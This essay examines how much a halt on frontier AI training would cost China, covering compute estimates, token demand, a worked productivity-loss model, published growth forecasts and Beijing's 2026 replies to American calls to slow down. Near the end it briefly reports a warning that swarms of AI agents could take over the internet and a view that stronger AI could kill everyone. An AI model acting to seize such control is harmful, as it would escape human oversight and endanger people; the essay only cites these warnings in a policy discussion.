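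Hardware may contribute more than these figures suggest. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings. Each unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A halt on training would not stop that improvement, but China would benefit only as far as it could buy or make the chips responsible for it.

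Cutting a model's price also doesn't reduce the cost of checking its answers. Suppose an office pays 1 yuan for a model to process a form and 4 yuan for a clerk to check it. A 13-fold cut in the model's price would lower the total from 5 yuan to about 4.08. A model reliable enough to halve the checking would lower the total to 3 yuan, even if the model still cost 1 yuan.

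## Does China have the computing power to profit from existing models?

Existing models are useful to China only if it has enough chips to run them. In 2026 a shortage of chips probably held back the heaviest users, especially companies running AI agents, but not most factories. The United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China. That gap matters more for how China would compare with the United States during a halt than for how much China could gain from existing models.

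### From 140 trillion tokens a day to 500 trillion

A model uses compute for every token it reads or writes. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per token for each parameter the model uses, compared with six in training. A short exchange with a chatbot might take 1,000 tokens. An agent takes many more because it works in steps, and at each step it may reread the full record of its work so far. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the agent reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the last and 210,000 in total. Storing intermediate results avoids some of this computation.

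CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes a company whose daily token use rose from under 3 billion in January to nearly 12 billion in April, when it handled more than 280,000 orders a day. That is about 43,000 tokens an order, roughly the same as in January, so the growth came from more orders rather than longer tasks.

China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to the National Data Administration. This was about 40 percent more than the 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025 that Zhu reported in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. In early 2025, the daily total was only a little over 1 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies,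 describes the 40 percent rise as "from last year", which here means since the end of 2025 rather than over a full year.

Later counts of daily token use disagree. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion tokens a day for June. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also counted about 500 trillion, nearly four times its December figure. But CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry (MIIT), counted just over 175 trillion for June. CAICT's December figure must have been at least 125 trillion, not 100 trillion, so the institutes are probably counting different things. Some counts may also include foreigners' use of Chinese models.

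Even the lower count is far more than people could use by chatting. If each of China's 700 million users of generative AI used 10,000 tokens a day, together they would use 7 trillion a day, or 4 percent of CCID's total. Most of the rest must come from agents, coding tools, long documents and automated services. If 100 million office workers each had an agent that used 10 million tokens a day, the agents alone would need 1,000 trillion tokens a day, twice the higher count.

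MIIT put the country's AI compute at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's Token Economy Emerges as a New Growth Engine* (2026). An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Processing 500 trillion tokens with a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If chips ran at 30 percent of their rated speed, this would occupy about half of China's AI compute for a day, while 175 trillion tokens would occupy less than a fifth. Larger models would raise both shares, and storing intermediate results would lower them.

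Rising prices and longer waits also suggest that capacity is tight. CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services, converted to a common basis, rose from 6.80 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. The average wait for the first token of an answer grew from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August. However, part of the price rise may reflect the end of a two-year price war, and CAICT attributes the longer waits partly to larger models and longer inputs. Customers have also been moving to more capable models, so the average price could rise even while the cost of any given level of performance falls.

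State television reported in November that China could not fill the gap in AI compute in the short term, according to Yicai's *China's Daily Token Calls Have Passed 500 Trillion* (2026). In People's Daily's *China's Daily Token Calls Passed 500 Trillion by June* (2026), Zhu Min, a vice-president of CCID, said that affordable compute was still not a solid base for AI in software. The main evidence against a shortage is MIIT's figure of 71.4 percent utilisation for computing facilities, which suggests some spare capacity, though idle chips in small, scattered clusters are hard to combine.

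### How large is the American lead?

The nine-to-one ratio comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the ratio between 9 and 12 to one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a lower estimate, from October. It finds that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one.

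Analysts make these estimates by adding up legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips, and allowing for chips that have worn out. They express the total in "H100-equivalents". According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed is a poor guide to inference performance, which often depends on how fast a chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C but 50 percent more memory bandwidth, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan.

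Estimates of China's chip supply are uncertain too. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total.

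Smuggling alone could explain most of the spread between the published ratios. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and smuggled chips would bring its total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If the United States has nine times the median estimate of China's total, the ratio could be anywhere between 6:1 and 11:1. The gap is large on any of these estimates. Google alone holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the highest estimate for China.

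Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include these chips. A post titled *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower number would add about a third to China's own stock. But this capacity depends on US permission, and the US government tightened the rules in November.

The American lead over China is larger in new chips than in installed ones. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, mainly because American export controls leave it short of high-bandwidth memory. If this production gap lasted through a long halt, China would fall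 further behind in compute even if its models caught up.

### Nine times as many AI workers

Avi Parrack argues that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not a lead of a few months in research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the side with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* made a similar case earlier under the heading "10x More AI Workers".

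Parrack also argues that the American advantage could grow. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research and development and an American laboratory matches it, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, so the ratio rises from nine to one to 17 to one. Compute also speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times faster.

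Parrack assumes the United States is pacing, so research continues. Under a full halt, the advantage in research speed would matter much less, because nobody could use it to build stronger models. The ratio of 17 to one would also no longer hold, since China would stop spending half its compute on developing stronger models.

The argument about deployment would still apply under a halt, and it would matter more because, with model quality fixed, countries would compete on how many copies they could run and how well they used them. Parrack assumes that American and Chinese models are equally good, which fits a freeze that lets China catch up. Under a strict cap, American models would stay better as well as more numerous.

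Nine times as many AI workers would produce less than nine times as much, however. By Parrack's own estimate, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square root. If returns fell off similarly across the economy, nine times the workers would do about three times as much useful work. They might do less where people have to check the results, because the supply of people would limit output.

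The comparison also measures China's loss relative to the United States, not the gain China would forgo. If a hospital in Chengdu uses AI to save its doctors an hour a day, they save that hour however many agents American hospitals run. The ratio of American to Chinese agents matters in war or cyberattacks, where one side's agents work against the other's. Parrack gives the example of several American AI defenders for each Chinese attacker, a prospect that would add to Beijing's distrust of any arrangement that fixed China in second place.

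### Can training chips do other work?

A halt would free chips for inference. Suppose a share *s* of China's AI compute now goes to training and the rest to inference. If companies moved all the training chips to inference, inference capacity would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* were 0.4, that factor would be about 1.67.

This would be a useful but one-time gain. China's official AI compute grew by a factor of 2.77 in the year to June, so a factor of 1.67 equals about six months of growth. Token use rose 40 percent in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, demand would absorb the freed capacity in about four and a half months.

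The value of *s* is unknown. CCID reports that the volume of data in inference has overtaken the volume in training, but this is little evidence of how chips are divided between the two. If the institute were counting tokens, inference would have overtaken training long ago, because 175 trillion tokens a day equals about 30 pretraining runs of 5.5 trillion tokens each. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a share of 0.4 may be too high for China as a whole. At 0.1, the gain would be only 11 percent.

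Some training chips could not be switched, or not to much effect:

- **Rented chips abroad.** Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips at offshore partners, according to Asia Society. A company could use these to serve foreign customers while its lease lasted. But Chinese ministries and hospitals could not easily send sensitive data to them, and the owners could rent them to someone else. Since they are outside China, they should not be counted in a domestic *s* at all.
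- **Huawei's large clusters.** The Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips to make up for the weakness of each one. Asia Society's account is that this works reasonably well for training but does much less to lower the cost of each token in inference. Such clusters could run models, though at a higher price.
- **Chips for permitted training.** Firms would still need some capacity to fine-tune existing models and to train small ones for their own industries.

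If companies could switch only half the domestic training chips, the gain at *s* = 0.4 would fall from 67 percent to 33 percent.

The United States would free chips too. If American companies used 60 percent of their compute for training and Chinese companies 40 percent, the American lead in inference before a halt would be six to one (3.6 units against 0.6). Once both sides had switched all their training compute to inference, the lead would be nine to one (9 units against 1). In this example, China would have more inference capacity than before but would be further behind the United States.

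Beijing could also redirect some of the computing capacity that serves foreign users to Chinese users, but developers would lose revenue. Asia Society reports that text models and general assistants earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, has presented tokens as a new export.

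### Small models, cheap power and factories

Efficient software can add as much capacity as the freed chips. Mooncake, an inference system developed by a team under the Chinese computer scientist Zheng Weimin, assigns one group of chips to processing users' questions and another to generating answers. Yicai reports that it handles 75 percent more requests on the same hardware. CAICT found that the same open model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another, so many operators still have room to improve.

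A company can also send simple jobs to a small model. A model with 3 billion parameters needs a tenth of the compute of one with 30 billion, by the rule of two operations per parameter. These savings would let China get more from its chips under any of the halts considered here. They would do little to close the gap with the United States, because American companies can use similar software and China's open-weight models.

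Electricity helps less, because it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. China is already moving data processing to its western regions, where wind and hydropower are plentiful. Guizhou province alone had 50 key data centres by late July, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). Electricity use by internet data services has grown by more than 40 percent this year, National Business Daily reports. Plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but China would need more of them. ChinaTalk estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of running a model, halving its price would cut the total by only 5 percent.

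The best reply to Parrack is that many of the gains China wants depend more on factories and data than on the number of AI workers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes applications as the area where China is most likely to dominate, since it already leads in most advanced manufacturing. An inspection model on a battery line uses little compute, and its value depends on how many batteries the factory makes. China may also have an advantage in medical data. One company told Asia Society's contributors that it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year, though this is the company's own account, and the records may not be accurate or consistent.

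This reply is weaker for software, finance and office work. Companies in these fields can use more agents almost as soon as they can pay for them, so the shortage of chips would directly limit how much China gained from existing models there.

### Chips or better models?

Most Chinese manufacturers still have to sort out their data, equipment and staff before chips or model quality becomes their main limit. Among the companies already using AI heavily, compute is probably a tighter limit than model quality for work that existing models do well, such as document handling. For general-purpose robots and unsupervised agents, better models matter more than compute, because running more copies of an unreliable agent does not make it reliable.

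The two limits also affect each other. Repeated attempts and AI checkers can partly make up for a weak model, but three attempts and a check of similar length would use four times as many tokens as a single attempt. A halt would therefore increase demand for inference chips in the uses where firms had been waiting for better models.

Over time, model quality would probably limit China more than compute would, because a halt would keep quality roughly constant while China kept adding chips. At last year's growth rate, China's AI compute would grow almost eightfold in two years. Even at 50 percent a year, it would more than double. The compute shortage could last much longer if China lost access to foreign chips and memory before its own factories could replace them.

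## How large would China's loss be?

China's loss from a halt would depend on how much better the models it prevented would have been and how much of the economy would have used them. With round numbers for both, the loss would be about 1 to 5 percent of output in the fifth year. Research on AI and productivity fits the lower and middle parts of that range better than the top, but it is a poor guide to a halt of ten years or more.

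### A formula for the loss

Let *a(t)* be the share of economic activity that uses AI in year *t*, and *q(t)* the productivity gain where people use it. AI then adds *a(t)q(t)* to output. A halt freezes *q* at its starting value, *q₀*, while *a* keeps rising. The loss in year *t* is therefore:

*a(t)* × (*q(t)* − *q₀*)

The inputs below are illustrative, not a forecast. AI use rises evenly from 20 to 50 percent of economic activity over five years. The 20 percent starting point is a guess, since official Chinese adoption rates range from about 10 to over 80 percent. Existing models raise productivity by 5 percent wherever firms use them. Without a halt, that gain would grow by 2 percentage points a year in the fast case and by half a percentage point in the slow case.

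| Year | Activity using AI | AI's contribution under a halt | Loss, fast case | Loss, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% of output | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.3% | 0.52% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 32% | 1.6% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 38% | 1.9% | 2.28% | 0.57% |
| 4 | 44% | 2.2% | 3.52% | 0.88% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5% | 5.00% | 1.25% |

In the fast case, *q* would have reached 15 percent by year five. The halt holds it at 5 percent, so the half of the economy using AI misses the other 10 points. With the halt, AI's contribution still rises from 1 to 2.5 percent of output in both cases, because more of the economy uses it. An official could truthfully report that AI Plus was adding more to output every year. No statistic would show the loss, because the models that would have produced the extra output were never built.

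### Longer halts and wider use

A short halt costs little in this example. In the fast case, losses add up to 1.8 percent of one year's output over the first two years and 12.6 percent over all five. The yearly loss accelerates because the gap in model quality and the number of users both grow. If AI use kept rising at the same pace, to 80 percent in year ten, the fast-case loss that year would be 16 percent of output, more than three times the loss in year five.

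However, the loss from a two-year halt is only this small if developers catch up as soon as it ends. If they resumed where they had stopped and improved models at the old speed, every later model would arrive two years late. China would still be losing 2 percent of output in year five, and the five-year total would be 7.1 percent of one year's output. Some catching up is likely, because chips would keep improving during the halt. Catching up would be harder if the halt also restricted research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would.

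The loss is also proportional to how fast *q* would have grown, so every loss in the fast case is four times the one in the slow case. People who agree about China's adoption of AI can therefore still disagree widely about how much a halt would cost.

The more widely China uses AI, the more output it would lose from a halt. If AI Plus failed and use stayed at 20 percent, the fast-case loss in year five would be 2 percent of output instead of 5. China's focus on wide use is therefore not a reason to expect a small loss. A country that trained frontier models but hardly used them would lose less output than one that put each new model into half its firms.

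The inference is right that wider use of existing models has value of its own. Without a halt, AI's contribution in the fast case would rise from 1 to 7.5 percent of output, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. Wider use of today's models accounts for 1.5 of those points, better models for firms that already use AI account for 2, and better models reaching new users account for 3. Under a halt, China would keep only the 1.5 points from wider use.

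### How much do better models add?

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how progress in language models affects productivity at work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts or writing analytical reports. Some worked without AI, and the others each had one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Base pay was the same for each completed task, and those with a model earned 81 percent more of it per minute because they worked faster. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8 percent.

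Merali then estimated the effect on the American economy over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent), labour's share of costs (57 percent) and the productivity gain on those tasks. Five more years of progress, which Merali uses as the average for the decade, would raise the gain on those tasks from 81 to 175 percent and produce a gain of 19.9 percent for the whole economy. If the models were frozen at 81 percent, the gain for the whole economy would be 9.2 percent. More than half of the projected gain would therefore depend on models that did not exist when Merali ran the experiment.

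In the formula, *q* would start at 9.2 percent and grow by about 2 percentage points a year over the first five years, which is close to the fast case. Growth would probably be slower in practice, because the tasks took less than an hour each and a firm that finishes a report sooner doesn't necessarily sell more. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records showing that chatbot adoption had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours.

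Merali also found that better models made people faster but didn't improve the quality of their work. On analytical tasks, the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 when they worked alone. People using a model scored about 4.3 whether it was weak or strong, because they made the best drafts worse. To get much higher quality from a better model, firms would have to change how they use AI, perhaps by letting it do more on its own.

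On tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, progress in the models had no statistically clear effect on speed. This result is less useful now because the participants had only a chat window with limited tools, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Faster progress in agents is the best reason to think *q* could grow by 2 points a year or more.

The loss would also depend on the type of halt. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain in speed to larger training runs and the rest mainly to better algorithms. A cap near the size of today's largest runs that didn't restrict research might therefore stop only about half of the improvement. This split is uncertain because the effect of computing power alone was not statistically significant.

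### Would firms adopt AI at the same pace?

The formula uses the same rate of AI adoption with and without a halt, but better models may speed adoption. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, so more firms can afford to use it. If slower adoption under a halt meant that AI reached only 40 percent of activity by year five, AI would add 2 percent to output instead of 2.5 percent, and the loss in the fast case would rise from 5 to 5.5 percent.

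A halt could also speed up adoption, because firms would have no reason to wait for the next model. If use reached 60 percent, the loss would fall to 4.5 percent in the fast case and from 1.25 to 0.75 percent in the slow case. If a halt raised use to 75 percent, the slow case would show no loss in year five. Higher adoption could not eliminate the loss in the fast case, because existing models would add only 5 percent to output even if the whole economy used them, compared with 7.5 percent without a halt.

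AI use in China may take longer than five years to reach 50 percent. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examines how earlier technologies spread in the United States. Ten years after each became easy to use, electricity had reached 23 percent, computers and the internet 40 percent and mobile phones 60 percent. If AI use in China rose from 10 to 30 percent in five years, the loss in year five would be 3 percent in the fast case and 0.75 percent in the slow case.

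Using a single value of *q₀* for every user also simplifies. Firms usually automate the easiest tasks first, so later users may gain less from the same model. If the first 20 percent of activity gained 5 percent and the next 30 percent gained only 3, existing models would add 1.9 percent to output in year five instead of 2.5. The loss from a halt would not necessarily shrink, because the harder tasks may be the ones that need better models. Research on firms does not settle whether each further use brings a smaller gain. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* notes that most studies record only whether a firm uses AI or invests in it.

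Progress in models can also have diminishing returns. If a job takes ten hours and AI can help with five of them, a model that halves those five hours saves 2.5 hours. The next halving saves only 1.25, and no model can save more than five unless it can also do some of the other work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent models of economic growth by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such "weak links" hold back growth even when AI automates most tasks. In a factory, the weak links may be deliveries, safety checks or the speed of a furnace. They make the slow case more plausible for much of China's industry.

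Firms would also get better at using the same model, so *q₀* would not stay at 5 percent. Filippucci and colleagues describe a J-curve, in which productivity rises slowly at first, while firms experiment, and faster once they have reorganised their work. But most of this learning would happen without a halt too, so it reduces the loss only to the extent that firms learn more when the technology stays the same.

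### Estimates of AI's effect on growth

Most published estimates use a similar formula with different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 6.8 percent.

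*The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, explains the difference. Acemoglu expects firms to find AI profitable for 4.6 percent of tasks and to save 27 percent of labour costs on each. Aghion and Bunel expect it to be profitable for 30 percent of tasks, with savings of 40 percent. Each total is the share of tasks multiplied by the savings rate and by labour's 57 percent share of costs.

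Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI will raise China's output by 1.2 percent after ten years in their low case and 3.5 percent in their high case. Filippucci and colleagues expect it to add 0.4 to 1 percentage point to China's annual growth in real income per person over the next decade. Goldman Sachs' *What advanced AI means for China's economic outlook* gives 0.2 to 0.3 points by 2030. An older baseline, in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, was much higher, at 0.7 to 1.3 points for most emerging economies. It assumed AI would be widely used within ten years.

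The table compares these estimates with the worked example as yearly averages, dividing ten-year totals by ten and the example's five-year rises by five. The estimates measure slightly different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | China, points a year | United States, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | – | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | – | 0.7 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | 0.12–0.35 | 0.18–0.54 |
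| Goldman Sachs, for 2030 | 0.2–0.3 | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.4–1 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, older baseline | 0.7–1.3 (most emerging economies) | 1.5 |
| Worked example, halt | 0.3 | – |
| Worked example, no halt, slow case | 0.55 | – |
| Worked example, no halt, fast case | 1.3 | – |

The slow case is well within the range for China, and the fast case is at the very top. But several of these estimates are better measures of what China would gain from AI during a halt than of what it would lose. Acemoglu, for example, treats the abilities of AI as fixed. Filippucci and colleagues use the language models of 2023 in their slow scenario, and the same models with extra software built on top in their other scenarios. A low figure of this kind is not evidence that better models would add little.

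Acemoglu's estimate also does not support the argument that existing models are so valuable that a halt would cost China little. If AI adds only 0.7 percent to output in ten years, China might lose little from a halt, but AI Plus would also bring it little. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu accepted in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that adoption in production was still slow. Faster progress would raise the loss from a halt, while slow adoption would limit it. If *q* grew by 3 points a year but AI reached only 30 percent of activity, the loss in year five would be 4.5 percent, close to the original fast case.

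Much higher estimates come from models in which AI takes over a large share of human work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. If China were on the extreme path, a one-year halt could cost it more than it would lose in year five of the fast case.

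Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to explode. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, which usually grow by about 2 percent a year. AI would then add 2 to 3 percentage points to annual growth. If half of that came from models that do not exist yet, a halt would cost 5 to 7.5 percent of output by year five. That loss would be at least as large as in the fast case, so a halt could cost a lot even without explosive growth.

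The IMF (2026) expects China's growth to slow from 4.5 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2030. At the 2030 rate, the fast-case loss in year five equals about 18 months of growth, and the slow-case loss equals about four months. Spread over five years, the fast-case loss would lower annual growth by about 1 percentage point, roughly as much as the slowdown the IMF expects by 2030.

### Is the United States more exposed?

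A given improvement in models would probably add less to output in China than in the United States. Cerutti and colleagues measured the share of jobs in each sector that AI can strongly affect. The share was higher in the United States than in China in every sector: 43 percent against 30 in most tradable goods, 67 against 43 in services and other work that countries seldom trade, and 85 against 58 in the sector that uses AI most. Weighted by each sector's share of GDP, the averages are about 66 percent for the United States and 41 percent for China. China has more manufacturing, and within each sector fewer of its people work in offices.

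Multiplying Merali's American figures by 41/66 to adjust for this difference gives China a *q₀* of 5.7 percent, close to the 5 percent in the worked example, and growth of about 1.3 points a year. With AI in use across half the economy, China's loss in year five would be about 3.3 percent of output, compared with 5.3 percent for the United States. Both estimates are probably too high because experiments tend to overstate what firms gain. The ratio between them is more reliable than either estimate, but it depends on robots staying much as they are.

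Cerutti and colleagues considered AI's effects on jobs but not on machines, and they warn that China's factories may gain more than their estimate suggests if AI improves their robots. Filippucci and colleagues left robots out. If the next few generations of models would make general-purpose robots useful, a halt before then could cause China to lose more than the United States because of its factories.

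Higher adoption could also close the gap between the two countries' gains from AI. Filippucci and colleagues expect almost the same gain for China as for the United States because they assume that Chinese firms use AI 50 percent more than American ones. Their statistical method predicted very low use in China, but several surveys supported the higher figure, which they use in most of their discussion. The more AI Plus raises adoption, the less China's industrial structure would protect it from a halt.

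The financial exposure is much more lopsided. Investors value American laboratories largely for the profits they expect from future models, and cloud companies are building data centres partly to train them. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that American growth would have been markedly weaker without AI investment. According to a report described in finews.asia's *J.P. Morgan PB*, China's AI sector is still far smaller than the American one. The much larger spending of American cloud companies supports this.

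A halt would lower American share prices more than Chinese ones. Lower share prices are not themselves a loss of output, but they might lead shareholders to spend less and would make it harder for laboratories to raise money. Some data-centre spending would continue, because companies would still need chips to run existing models.

China is also exposed to American AI spending through its exports. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to China's nominal growth in the first four months of 2026, and that about a quarter of American AI investment goes to foreign companies, mostly in Asia. Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026), an article by Lu Zhe, chief economist at Soochow Securities, puts these exports at 1.5 trillion yuan over the same months, up 37 percent from a year earlier. They accounted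 for 44 percent of the growth in Chinese exports.

The formula leaves out the effect on AI-related exports, which could at first matter more than forgone productivity. If a halt merely stopped these exports from growing, China could lose up to about 1 percentage point of growth in the first year, about twice the fast-case loss of 0.52 percent. The loss would probably be smaller, because the goods contain imported parts and some of the demand comes from companies that run models but don't train them. But even a short halt would cost China more than the formula suggests if it caused a sharp fall in data-centre building.

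A worldwide halt would still cost China much less than one it observed alone. Filippucci and colleagues modelled what happens when one country does not adopt AI and all others do. That country gets cheaper imports, but its exporters lose sales to more productive rivals. Under a worldwide halt, foreign firms would not get better models either, so Chinese exporters would not lose sales in this way.

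### Harms that a halt would avoid

Better models would also do some harm, which the formula doesn't subtract, so it gives a gross loss. Job displacement is the easiest of these harms to quantify. Korinek and colleagues estimate that unemployment would rise by only 0.1 percentage points in their modest scenario, but that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed in their extreme one. Caixin's *AI Boom Raises Fears of Uneven Economic Gains* (2026) reports that economists warn labour-market disruption could come before broad productivity gains. If so, China would avoid the most harm and forgo the least output in the first years of a halt.

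As a rough illustration, suppose better models would have left an extra 1 percent of Chinese workers out of work in year five, and that wages make up half of output. Avoiding those job losses would be worth about 0.5 percent of output, which is a tenth of the fast-case loss and two-fifths of the slow-case loss. The offset would probably be smaller in the slow case, though, because slower progress would presumably displace fewer people. Subtracting the offset from the loss does not double-count it, because Filippucci and colleagues hold the share of people in work constant and Cerutti and colleagues do not model unemployment in detail.

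A halt would prevent only the additional displacement of workers by better models. Existing models would still displace workers, because firms would keep adopting them and AI Plus orders officials to help. If training resumed, some of the additional displacement would only be delayed. A delay still has value when it gives people time to retrain or lets older workers retire before AI takes over their jobs.

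Job losses from AI could be especially harmful to China in the next few years. Caixin's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026) describes an economy with a five-year property slump, falling prices and weak consumer demand, and recommends a slower rollout of autonomous technology and stronger safety nets. People who lose their wages spend less, so other firms sell less too. Weak demand also limits the benefit of better models, since a factory that can't sell everything it makes gains little from being able to make more. Automation becomes more useful over a longer period, because China's workforce is ageing and the country will need machines to do work it lacks people for.

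The political effects may worry Beijing more than the lost output. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that each point of growth from AI could bring more social disruption. Singer is most concerned about graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees. A student who enters university at 18 may find the whole field changed by 22. Estimates of lost wages do not include the cost of unrest or of the policing and welfare spending that might follow.

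Singer also reports that experts advising a Chinese standards body have considered rarer and more serious dangers, including terrorists' misuse of open-weight models and models that help novices make biological weapons. Suppose better models brought a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that cost 20 percent of output. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Avoiding that risk would be worth 0.2 percent of output a year, which is more than the slow-case loss in year one but far less than the loss in year five. People who think much stronger AI could kill everyone, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does, would consider a loss of a few percent of output small compared with that danger.

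## If a halt would cost China little, why has Beijing rejected slowing down?

No government offered Beijing a halt in 2026. The American calls that it dismissed were mostly for pacing, which would slow the development of frontier models without stopping it, and the best known came with a demand to keep advanced chips away from China. Chinese officials and state media objected mainly that the United States wanted to stay ahead. That objection concerns China's position relative to the United States, so it is little evidence of how much output China would lose. Beijing could expect to lose almost nothing from slower models and still refuse a deal that kept the United States ahead.

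### The September calls and Beijing's reply

The American proposal closest to a halt came from Anthropic in June. The company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to the broadcaster Channels TV. A real pause would require companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic gave as evidence that models could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and that later models could handle tasks of 12 hours.

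By September the request was milder. On the 12th, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, adding that "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made similar calls the same weekend. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says one of Amodei's reasons was that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

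Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Yet he wrote in the same essay that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation.

Beijing replied on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he spoke of spreading "threat narratives", a slightly less colourful phrase. The fuller exchange published by the Russian news agency Sputnik shows that the reporter had asked about both the call to slow down and the claim that China's strength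 in AI endangered American security. Guo's answer fits the second much better than the first. He advocated open and inclusive development and did not mention the pace of AI.

Other parts of the Chinese state were blunter. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the Commerce Ministry called the essay more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan noted that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. An editorial in the state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

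Two days later the same newspaper extended the charge to Americans who opposed a slowdown. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to protect their country's dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down itself.

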